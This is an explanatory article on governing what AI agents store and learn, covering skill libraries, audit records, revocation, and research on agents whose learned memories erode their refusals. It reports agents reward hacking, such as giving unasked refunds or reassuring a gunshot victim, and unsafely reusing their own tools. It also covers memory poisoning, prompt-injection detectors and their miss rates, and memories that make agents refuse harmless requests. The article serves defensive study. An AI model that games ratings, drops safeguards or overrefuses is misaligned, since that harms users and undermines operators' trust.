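# Governing what AI agents learn: how to audit, validate, trace and revoke learned skills

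## What an agent learns and where it is stored

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It is built around a large language model, which is trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Software around the model turns part of its output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Companies use agents to repair software, operate desktop programs and handle customer requests.

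By default, such an agent keeps nothing from one task to the next. The model works only with the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount, and the surrounding software clears that window when the task ends. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new.

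Developers have therefore begun to give agents a store that persists after the task ends. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, call an agent always-on when its behaviour depends on such a store, even if it runs only once a day. They point out that checking an agent's current instructions and permissions is no longer enough to show that it is safe. That check covers nearly everything that matters when an agent has no store, but an agent with one can behave differently next month even if nobody has changed the model or the program around it.

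### Records, skills and weights

An agent learns from *traces*, each of which records what the agent saw, did and got back during one task. Traces are long and most of their content is of no further use, so the agent has to condense them.

An agent may store what it learns as a *memory record*, a fact, preference or lesson that it can retrieve in a later task, for example that the payments team deploys on Thursdays. It may also write a *learned skill*, a reusable procedure (text, code or both) based on its own experience, and later retrieve it from a store called the *skill library*. Jiang and colleagues relate the two to the distinction in psychology between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Errors in the two have different consequences because, as Ding and colleagues observe, the model may still weigh a recalled fact against other evidence, whereas the agent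 carries out a recalled skill.

What an agent learns can also end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Internalisation* means training a skill into the weights so that the agent no longer needs the written version. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on changing skill libraries, notes that testers can examine such a skill only through the model's behaviour, since there is no text to read or edit.

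The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Li finds six things called "skill" in the literature, from program code to bare labels for what an agent can supposedly do. Form doesn't determine the category either, since the same function counts as a tool if a developer supplies it and as a skill if the agent proposes, revises and keeps it. Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, describes a working system that keeps its memory inside a skill file and reads both in the same way. The system still writes them differently, appending to its history but overwriting its skills. An overseer has reason to want both the current skill and a history, because overwriting a skill without keeping a history also erases the evidence for the old version.

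### The learning loop

A few symbols make the process easier to follow. Let Mₜ be everything in the store when task number t begins, and let qₜ be the task. Then:

mₜ = R(Mₜ, qₜ)

τₜ = A(qₜ, mₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, τₜ)

Before the task, a retrieval step R selects the part of the store that seems relevant, mₜ. The agent A works on the task with that material available and produces a trace, τₜ. An update step U then uses the old store and the new trace to produce the store for the next task. The weights can stay the same throughout, but two copies of one agent will still act differently if their stores differ.

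What the agent retrieves also affects the trace it learns from next. An agent that has learned one way to handle a certain error will keep producing traces of that way and none of the alternatives.

Many proposals put a condition on the update. In the version of Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, the store gains a new skill s only if a check V returns 1:

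Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {s}, provided that V(s) = 1

A store written this way can only grow. Li allows for ten kinds of change, including refining a skill, merging two, splitting one and removing those that are no longer useful, and says that almost no existing method supports all ten.

### How a trace becomes a skill

The pattern goes back to Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, one component proposed increasingly difficult tasks, and when the agent completed a new task, its solution became a candidate skill. Voyager stored each skill as code with a short description, so that it could find the right one for a later task.

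The surveys disagree on how Voyager checked its candidate skills. Jiang and colleagues list self-verification. Li lists a unit test, as do Badhe and colleagues. A unit test is a small program that compares a result with the expected one. The difference matters less in Minecraft, where the game shows clearly whether the agent now holds an iron pickaxe. Few workplaces give such a clear signal, so it matters more there whether the judge is independent of the system that wrote the skill.

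Later systems follow much the same path. The agent, or another model that reads its traces, proposes a skill. A *verifier*, which may be a test, a person, the environment or another model, judges whether the skill succeeds. The *admission gate* is the check a candidate must pass before it enters the library. A strict gate includes testing the candidate on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in writing the skill. The library should store each skill with its *provenance*, the record of where it came from, including what the agent derived it from. When a later task looks similar, the software retrieves the skill and puts it into the context window. The agent then executes the skill, which produces a new trace.

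That trace may show that a skill needs revision. A skill can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong because the tools or services it relies on have changed, which is called *skill drift*. Voyager could do little about either problem. Li places it among the simplest systems, which add and refine skills but cannot merge or remove them. Research on the later stages is very recent. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

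### What a skill file contains

Skills are now commonly stored as folders, in a format called Agent Skills that the AI company Anthropic published in late 2025. Each folder holds a text file named SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions, and it may also hold scripts and other supporting files. The agent always has the description in its context, but it reads the instructions only when the description seems to match the task, and it uses the scripts only when it needs them. This leaves more of the context window free for the work itself.

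An invented example will serve from here on. Consider an agent that repairs failed software deployments. A deployment puts a new version of a program into service. While it runs, the deployment software keeps a lock file on disk, which marks that a process is at work, so that a second process will wait. One night a deployment crashes and leaves its lock file behind. The next attempt stops with an error. The agent deletes the file and tries again, the deployment goes through, and the agent writes down what it has learned:

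```
clear-deploy-lock/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/clear_and_retry.sh

Contents of SKILL.md:

name: clear-deploy-lock
description: Use when a deployment fails with
  the error "could not acquire lock".

1. Delete the lock file in the release folder.
2. Retry the deployment.
3. If it completes, report the failure as repaired.
```

Jiang and colleagues define a skill by four parts, S = (C, π, T, R), and this skill has all four. C is the condition under which the skill applies, in this case the error message. π is the procedure, here to delete and retry. T is the condition for stopping, and R is the name and signature by which the agent or another program can call the skill. The fault is in C, because an error message about a lock appears whether the process that made the lock has died or is still working, and the procedure is safe only if it has died. The agent learned from only one trace, in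 which the process was dead.

For libraries that change over time, Li adds three parts to the definition: how the skill may be edited, how it can be checked, and which earlier version it replaces. The file above has none of them, and an engineer reading it could not tell that the rule is based on a single success.

If someone repairs the file by adding a warning to the instructions, the agent might not read it. Kang compared an agent that saw only the description of a lesson with one that had the full text, in eight runs each on one selected task. The agent with the description never failed, and the agent with the full text failed once. These are far too few runs to generalise from, but on this task the short description was evidently enough, and a reviewer who read only the instructions would have missed it.

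### Why permissions do not settle the matter

Two weeks later, another team's agent uses the same library and gets the same error message. This time the lock belongs to a deployment that is still converting a database. The agent retrieves the skill, deletes the file and starts a second process while the first is still running. The database may end up half converted, and if the second process finishes, the agent will report that the failure is fixed.

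Every action in this story may have been within the rules. The agent is allowed to delete files in the release folder, since clearing up after failures is part of its job, and to start deployments. Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill should run only if the current context permits every tool it declares. The lock-file skill meets that condition. A tighter limit on the agent's authority would prevent this accident, but it would also block the many repairs in which deleting the file is correct.

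The mistake is in the rule, which persists after the night when it made sense. Agents apply it whenever a new situation resembles the old one on the surface. Some designs deliberately spread rules to agents that never saw the original trace. Li describes one such research system, SkillClaw, which revises a shared set of skills from the interactions of many users. Learned skills also may not help on balance. In one benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, skills that agents had written for themselves slightly lowered their success rate.

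Software firms already use code review and version control to manage scripts like this one, and much of what follows borrows from those practices. But Li argues that ordinary version control records only who edited a file and when, not which trace gave rise to a skill or which test justified accepting it. A learned skill needs a record of both because there is no colleague to ask about it, as there would be for a script written by a person.

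### Four tasks, and how far existing systems cover them

Governing what an agent learns involves four tasks. *Auditing* means checking what goes into memory and where it came from. *Validating* means testing a skill before the agent reuses it. *Attributing* means working out how much a given skill or memory record contributed to a result. *Revoking* means withdrawing a skill or record because it is harmful, wrong or no longer authorised.

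Instead of revoking a skill, an operator can take the milder step of *suspending* it, which stops its use while someone examines it, or *retiring* it because it no longer helps. *Soft revocation* marks an item as invalid but keeps it in the store. Even deletion may leave a *residual copy*, material such as notes, logs or cached files from which the agent can rebuild the skill. In the example, the original trace would be enough to rebuild it.

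Several surveys published in 2026 divide the life of a skill or memory into stages, and their divisions reflect different priorities. Jiang and colleagues list seven stages, with no separate one for a check before storage. Li lists eight and treats admission as the most important boundary. Badhe and colleagues list nine, ending with evaluation and security governance. Ding and colleagues, who write about stored state in general, list ten, and only they make forgetting and rollback separate stages.

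They labeled each of the 435 works in their collection with every stage it touches. Retrieval was the most common label, with 269 works, followed by writing, with 200. The table matches the four tasks to the nearest stages in their scheme. The terms don't match exactly, because "validate" covers both checking a record's origin and deciding whether to admit it, and "audit" means tracing an action back to the records behind it, which is closer to attribution.

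| Task | What it would mean for the lock-file skill | Nearest stage in Ding and colleagues | Works, of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Find the trace behind the rule and see that there is only one | Validate | 87 |
| Validate | Try the rule on held-out failures, some with a live process | Validate | 87 (the same works) |
| Attribute | Find the later deployments that used the rule and ask what it changed | Audit | 88 |
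| Revoke | Withdraw the rule and its copies, and repair what it damaged | Forget; rollback | 66; 27 |

These figures show what researchers have written about, not what works. Ding and colleagues say that most of the 87 works under "validate" address validation only implicitly, by filtering at retrieval. The count of 27 under "rollback" combines work on restoring stored facts, unwinding half-finished tasks, and undoing effects in the outside world. No work in the collection reports how often recovery from a corrupted store succeeds or what resources it requires.

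The counts are tentative because the collection is not exhaustive and the labels come from a single pass, though a second coder checked 236 of the works and agreed with the stage labels to a pooled score of 0.82. The search deliberately looked for work on governance, so the shortage of such work is unlikely to be an artefact of the search. The shortage is also shrinking, as the share of works that touch on forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in the incomplete figures for 2026. The share for rollback alone stayed below 10%.

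The surveys of skills give a somewhat better picture of checking before storage. Among the systems that Badhe and colleagues compare, SkillRL runs unit tests before it stores a skill and AutoSkill has a language model judge it, while Skill0, which trains skills into the model, has no such check. Follow-up after storage is weaker. Jiang and colleagues rate how much attention 19 systems, most of them older, give to each stage. Ten make storage a primary focus, but only one of them, the game-playing agent CRADLE, gives the same weight to evaluating and updating what it has stored.

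Coverage can also be narrower in operation than on paper. Kang audited one deployed system that had a ledger for changes to its memory and skills. Each entry was meant to pair a change's expected effect with the effect later observed, but only one of the system's four write routes reached the ledger.

Ding and colleagues address the argument that all this is sensible triage, since much of what an agent stores is disposable and the agent can overwrite a preference or cached plan that turns out to be wrong. They accept this for short-lived state. Their claim covers only state that an agent both keeps and acts on with consequences, such as the lock-file skill. Overwriting that skill would protect the next deployment, but the half-converted database would still need repair, and without a record of which deployments used the rule, nobody would know where else to look.

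## How learning from experience goes wrong

The lock-file skill caused damage without an attacker. Attackers can also plant false records in a store, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from self-modifying AI, lists both attacks and ordinary adaptation as sources of unsafe errors. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for cases where an agent's own learning changes it in unintended ways, with undesirable or harmful results. Two of their experiments concern memory, and one concerns tools that agents write for themselves.

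### A coding agent that stops refusing

The first memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses records of its past runs into strategies. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and spent three rounds on 50 problems from a standard set of software repair tasks. Shao and colleagues then gave the agent 160 requests to write malicious software, once with an empty memory and once with the learned strategies in its context window. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

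Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests. With memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share the judge counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the agent had learned only from ordinary repair work.

The experiment does not show which part of the added text had this effect. The second prompt contained both the strategies and an instruction to use them to help complete the current task, and that instruction itself encourages the agent to complete it. When the researchers instead told the agent that the memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The wording around the memories therefore affects refusals, but this change recovered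 only about a quarter of those lost.

### Following whatever earned good ratings

The second experiment concerns what Shao and colleagues call *deployment-time reward hacking*, in which an agent already in use picks the action that was associated with good ratings in the past, even when that action works against the user or the company. Their simplest example is a customer service agent that has learned that refunds please people and starts offering them to customers who have not asked.

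The 40 hand-written test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model six past interactions, three successful and three failed, and then a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Across seven models, the average unsafe rate was 71.8%, with GPT-5 the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. No model gave an unsafe answer when it had no memory.

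The researchers supplied the memories in this test, so no agent learned anything. The customer service prompt also named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. The result shows that models follow a slanted history when they have one, but it cannot show how often a real agent would build one up.

The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B as the agent and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60, when it jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. A tester who examined the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. If a single entry can do this, testing every few months offers little protection, and an operator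 would need to test again whenever the agent writes something new that affects its decisions.

The simulation is weak evidence of how likely such a collapse is, because it used only ten queries and each one moves the rate by ten percentage points. The simulated customers may also have encouraged the misconduct. The only evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix is for a sales conversation about a drone. It tells the evaluator to give a high score only if the agent lies about the product, and at most 0.2 out of 1 if the agent is honest. If the service simulation used a similar prompt, the agent was learning from customers designed to reward misconduct.

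### Tools that agents write for themselves

For tools, Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive into a folder, and may write and store a small program to do this. It then has to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder, so that unpacking it overwrites a system file. The pair tests whether the agent reuses its program without checking for such a path.

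Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so its own score warrants some caution. On average, the stored tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task required.

An admission gate that inspects only the tool would therefore miss almost half of these failures. In one of the researchers' extra examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool worked as intended, but it left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

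### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models in February 2026 and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several of them also worked on the 2025 paper, so largely the same group ran both sets of tests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes. For memory, it gives the rate first without and then with the slanted history.

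| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Reuse of own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 | 56 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 32 |
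| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 | 40 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 | 52 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 | 52 |

The 40 cases are spread over four domains, so a ten-point difference within a domain is a single case. The jump in customer service is far too large to be explained that way. In sales, ten of the eleven models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without any memory, whereas the 2025 paper reported no unsafe answers without memory, so much of the unsafe behavior in sales is unrelated to learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answer in any domain, which shows that a model can resist a slanted history, but it still reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases.

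The tool rates, 24% to 56%, are lower than those of 2025. This may be progress, but the two tests used different models, and Liu and colleagues count a failure only if the agent reused a stored tool. An agent without stored tools therefore cannot fail, so their "before" rate is zero by definition. A more useful baseline would be an agent that writes new code for the second task, since that code might be just as vulnerable.

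Adding safety reminders to the prompt had uneven results. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models got worse in sales, by two cases each. In a related test, the agents encountered malicious code that the researchers had hidden in software projects from the internet. A reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe rate from 86% to 3% in that test, but the rate stayed at 40% for its own tools. A general reminder to be careful evidently did not lead that model to examine code it had written itself.

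### Evidence from other teams

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled study by a separate group. Agents wrote their own memories while doing only harmless tasks on simulated websites and in a simulated household, and were then given harmful instructions from three benchmarks. The unsafe rate rose in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks), by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% on one web benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a clean record in the Shanghai memory test, went from 17% to 23%.

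These increases are much smaller than those in the hand-written cases and are probably a better guide to what ordinary learning does. Zhao and colleagues also ruled out another explanation, that any longer prompt might distract a model from its safety training. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate on the web benchmark was 38%, close to where it had started.

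They attribute the decline to what the memories contain. Memories of successful tasks describe how to continue and finish, but rarely when to stop. The more of them the agent retrieved, the more often it acted unsafely. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made the agent refuse harmless ones.

Some of the measured decline in safety reflects greater competence. In some of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that the agent had earlier failed only because its output was in the wrong format, and the memories had taught it the right one. These made up 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe on the household benchmark, depending on the model. The agent is still more dangerous after such a change, but the change doesn't always mean it has become less cautious.

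*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback by running agents with and without a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The researchers put misleading entries into memory at the start, and unsafe rates were high from the first round, so this is not a clean case of learning without an attacker. In the question-and-answer cases, DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe rate fell from 84% to 81% over three rounds without the simulated user and rose from 85% to 89% with it. That model got steadily worse only when the biased feedback was added to the misleading entries. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and the researchers report that it agreed with human labels 96.2% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. That figure needs an explanation, because a single pass over 50 responses can only give an even whole-number percentage.

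One experiment found no decline in agents' resistance to attacks. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then tested four models with one agent's rewritten file against 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rates fell by 3 to 20 percentage points across the four models, though for two of them the difference was a single attack.

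Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned caution because so much of the discussion on Moltbook concerned security. If so, the result is compatible with the others, since what an agent learns depends on what it encounters. Their test also measured resistance to trickery, whereas the earlier ones measured willingness to carry out harmful requests or to chase ratings. Theirs is the only one of these experiments in which agents learned on a live platform, and it lasted two days. Zhao and colleagues followed agents for up to 800 steps in simulation. In both studies, the agents had far less experience than one that a company has used for a year.

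### Does governance decide the outcome?

Learning can also make an agent worse at its job. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper mostly by researchers at Amazon's cloud division, claims that whether this happens depends on how the agent's lessons are governed, not on how many it has. Their agent looked at a 20-day price chart for one of five large technology shares and forecast the next five days. It learned rules from 2013 to 2016, and the researchers tested it on 2017.

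The study compared four versions of an agent. The first had no learned rules, and the second kept every rule it had drawn from its mistakes. The third scored its rules and rewrote them when they failed, which lost the evidence for the old wording. The fourth, the governed version, logged when each rule had helped or hurt, and switched off rules that kept failing without deleting them or their logs. It also wrote higher-level guidance on which rule to prefer and when to make no forecast.

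The agent without rules predicted the price's direction correctly 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 46.3% when the agent kept every rule, was 51.1% when it rewrote rules, and rose to 56.5% with governed rules. The largest fall in the value of the investments was 34.5% without rules and 13.0% with governed rules.

That is good evidence that unmanaged lessons can hurt, and weaker evidence for the claim about governance and quantity. The governed agent had fewer active rules in its context than it had learned, and the experiment did not vary the number of rules separately. It would have been useful to compare it with an agent that had the same number of rules switched off at random, especially as Zhao and colleagues found that quantity alone made agents less safe. The governed version also combined several measures, so these results don't show which of them had an effect.

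The setting is also narrow. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one domain in a mostly rising market, and they offer their conclusion as a working hypothesis. The spread they report comes from five runs on the same year, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in other years. They also don't compare the method with always predicting a rise, a natural baseline in such a market. The study measured forecasting, not safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety. A rule that improves forecasts could still lead an agent to take risks that its owner never approved.

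### Four causes, and what could catch each

Some lessons are wrong from the start. If the first deployment had failed because of a brief network fault, any retry would have succeeded, but the agent would still have credited the deletion of the lock file. Other examples are the vulnerable archive tools and false memories of having permission, which the EAL-Bench benchmark tests. An audit that compares the lesson with its trace can catch such errors, and so can testing the lesson before admitting it. For code, Shao and colleagues recommend an automatic scan for known weaknesses, though they did not try it.

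A lesson can also be correct in the situation where the agent learned it but wrong in others. The lock-file skill as written has this problem, as do the tool for removing personal details and many of the harmless memories in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Held-out tasks can expose the problem if some of them are cases where the skill should not run. Testers will not think of every such case, so the agent also needs to check that a skill applies before reusing it. For the lock-file skill, it could check whether the process that made the lock is still alive.

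Some lessons pass every test when the agent learns them but later go stale. A rule about share prices stops working when the market changes, and the lock-file skill would fail if a new version of the deployment software kept its locks somewhere else. Only a record of results over time can reveal this, and someone then has to suspend, repair or retire the skill.

If nobody maintains an agent's learned skills, faults pile up. Jiang and colleagues warn of "skill debt", by analogy with technical debt, which is what programmers call shortcuts in code that make later work harder. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, describe it as a build-up of unverified, overlapping or outdated skills, where the user cannot tell which ones the agent used or whether they helped, but they do not measure it. *SkillOps* (2026), which presents a system for maintaining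 skill libraries, adds that such defects may make the library less reliable as a whole even when each skill works by itself. Testing skills one at a time would then miss part of the problem.

Lessons that improve the score instead of serving the goal are harder to catch because the evidence appears to support them. In the refund case, a log of results like Amazon's would have recorded repeated high ratings, and the agent would have trusted the rule more. Share prices were a good test of that method partly because the score, money gained or lost, is close to what an investor wants. Customer ratings are a less direct measure of a company's goals. The third step of the lock-file skill has the same weakness, because it counts any completed deployment as a repair. A useful verifier would check whether the database is intact.

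## Auditing what is written into memory

Auditing begins when an agent tries to store something. Whoever runs the agent must decide whether it may keep the item, and record enough about the item for someone to reconsider that decision later. The record matters as much as the decision, because checks made when an item is stored miss a great deal.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways that agents write to memory. A piece of text may tell the agent to remember something, or the agent's standing instructions may ask it to save whatever seems useful. The software may summarise a long session before it clears the context window. The agent may also turn a finished task into a skill, which is how the lock-file skill arose. HERMES, one of the two agent systems tested in the paper, saves skill files without any inspection of their content.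 When the agent later revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Such an agent would have trusted the lock-file skill more after each completed deployment.

### What an auditable record contains

An audit record sits beside the stored lesson and describes where the lesson came from and what supports it. For the lock-file lesson it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the lock-file lesson |
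|---|---|
| Source trace | The trace of one failed deployment, under an identifier that the software assigned |
| Origin of each input | Error message and completion message, both from the company's deployment software; no text from users or the internet |
| Verifier | The deployment software reported completion; no person and no database test confirmed the repair |
| Time | The night of the crash, with the version number of the deployment software |
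| Scope | One team's service, after a crash that had ended the process holding the lock |
| Derived from | That trace alone; no earlier memory records or skills |

These entries let someone who was not there that night see the skill's weaknesses. An auditor who compared the scope field with the skill's much broader description could have restricted the skill to the first team until someone tested it elsewhere.

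*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which describes a system for controlling who may see a stored memory, has a similar list that includes the participants, the audience, the source identifiers, the time of writing and the policy version in force at that time. A record for skills also needs the verifier, since an auditor wants to know both who may read the lesson and whether it worked.

The system's strictest rule is that the model may write the content of a memory but may never create or change a source identifier. Ordinary program code creates each identifier from the input that arrived. If the output has a source missing or one too many, the system withholds or quarantines it. The rule is strict because, as Dash and colleagues point out, the model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from when text from several sources shares a context window.

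Even an honest list of sources can be incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) presents DerivAudit, which checks each proposed memory twice, once against only the passages the agent cited and once against more of the history before the memory was written. If the cited passages do not support the memory but the wider history does, the memory is sound and only its provenance needs repair. The method ignores later events and does not count earlier memories as independent evidence for a claim that rests on the same history. In the lock-file case, the agent might cite only the successful retry. The wider history would also show that the old process had died, but neither the cited passage nor the wider history would support a rule for every lock error.

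A list of sources also doesn't show what each source contributed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' actions, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. An auditor who reads "derived from" as "supported by" would accept the lock-file rule because it came from a real trace.

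### Filtering at the moment of writing

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before a memory is stored, when it is retrieved, or just before it affects a decision. If a defence blocks a record before storage, that record cannot influence later tasks or spread into other records, and nobody has to withdraw it.

*MemForm* (2026) describes the usual filters. A keyword filter searches the proposed text for fixed patterns, such as commands addressed to the agent. A model acting as judge returns a decision, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short reason. A sanitiser applies fixed rules and then has a model clean the text before the agent stores it.

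Most tests of such filters concern *memory poisoning*, in which an outsider gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory through material the agent reads in its normal work. Dash and colleagues tested four tools designed to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in such material. The table gives percentages for the tools as supplied.

| Tool | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged | Detected, with telltale wording | Detected, without it |
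|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that read like ordinary facts or past experiences. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the tools on examples of memory poisoning, saw little overall improvement, and concluded that the weakness is structural. Their results for PIGuard are somewhat more encouraging, since its detection of plain-looking attacks rose from 18% to 47%, though the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%.

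A stronger result comes from *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), in which a developer tested their own product. Karunanidhi added plainly worded false statements to an assistant's memory until they made up 1.2% of the stored material. The assistant's accuracy on a standard test of long-term memory fell from 85% to 30%. The product screens everything before storing it, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. In a separate test, it had caught 83% of hidden instructions while flagging only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

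Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would not help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Detecting the error would require already having the correct answer. The same argument applies to honest mistakes. "Delete the lock file and retry" is an ordinary maintenance instruction, and a filter that checks only those words has no basis for rejecting it.

An operator can also have the agent save less to memory. In tests by Dash and colleagues, HERMES stored the attacker's content in 67% of cases on average, compared with 34% for OpenClaw, which saves less freely. For the route that turns a task into a skill, which only HERMES has, the rate was 58%. Once stored, the content affected a later session in 65% of cases on HERMES and 17% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from their design, though another model might give different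 rates.

### Records that are harmless one at a time

A filter that examines each record separately can also miss records that are harmful only in combination. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,227 test cases of three kinds. In the first, a single record is openly harmful. In the second, several records are each plausible and cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together. In the third, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the planted content changed the agent's answer as intended, averaged over models.

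| Defence | Single record | Several together | Under a trigger | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Model as judge before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Weighting by source at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Combination of methods | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only a little over half of the multi-record ones, a gap that Gao and colleagues stress. The filters are still worth having, since they cut every kind of attack substantially and left accuracy on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, at about 94%. The contrast with Karunanidhi's zero out of 360 is smaller than it looks, because Gao and colleagues wrote their single records so that the harm was visible in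 the text.

Notes in an agent's memory can cause harm in combination even without an attacker. Suppose the memory contains two true notes: the reporting service often leaves old lock files behind, and old lock files are safe to delete. When the service next reports a lock, an agent that retrieves both notes may delete a file that is in use. A reviewer who saw the notes on different days would have approved both.

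Gao and colleagues measured such combinations by removing records and running the task again. Let r be the agent's answer with everything it retrieved, r₋ᵢ its answer without record i, and d a measure of how far two answers differ. Then:

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Here Δᵢ is the influence of one record, and Ωᵢⱼ shows whether two records act together. If the agent needs both notes to make the mistake, removing either or both prevents it. With d equal to 1 for a changed answer, all three distances are 1, and so is Ωᵢⱼ. If either note alone were enough, removing just one would change nothing, and Ωᵢⱼ would be −1. Ωᵢⱼ averaged 0.18 in the cases with several records. Removing the planted records restored the right answer in 89% of those cases, which is good evidence that they had caused the wrong one.

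The method works after retrieval, when it is clear which records the agent has combined. Applying it before storage would be far harder, because a store of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, some errors arise only when three or more records are combined, and nobody can list in advance every situation that might trigger a dormant error. An audit record helps here by letting someone return to a record that looked harmless when the agent stored it.

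### Tracking where records came from

Since the wording of a record reveals so little, many designs rely on its source. *Provenance tracking* attaches a source to each record and keeps the links when the agent derives new records from old ones. *MutMem* (2026) describes MemLineage, which signs each entry cryptographically and keeps a log in which any later change is detectable. MemLineage also keeps a graph showing how records were derived from one another. If a record derives from an outside source, even indirectly, the system can refuse to let it justify a sensitive action.

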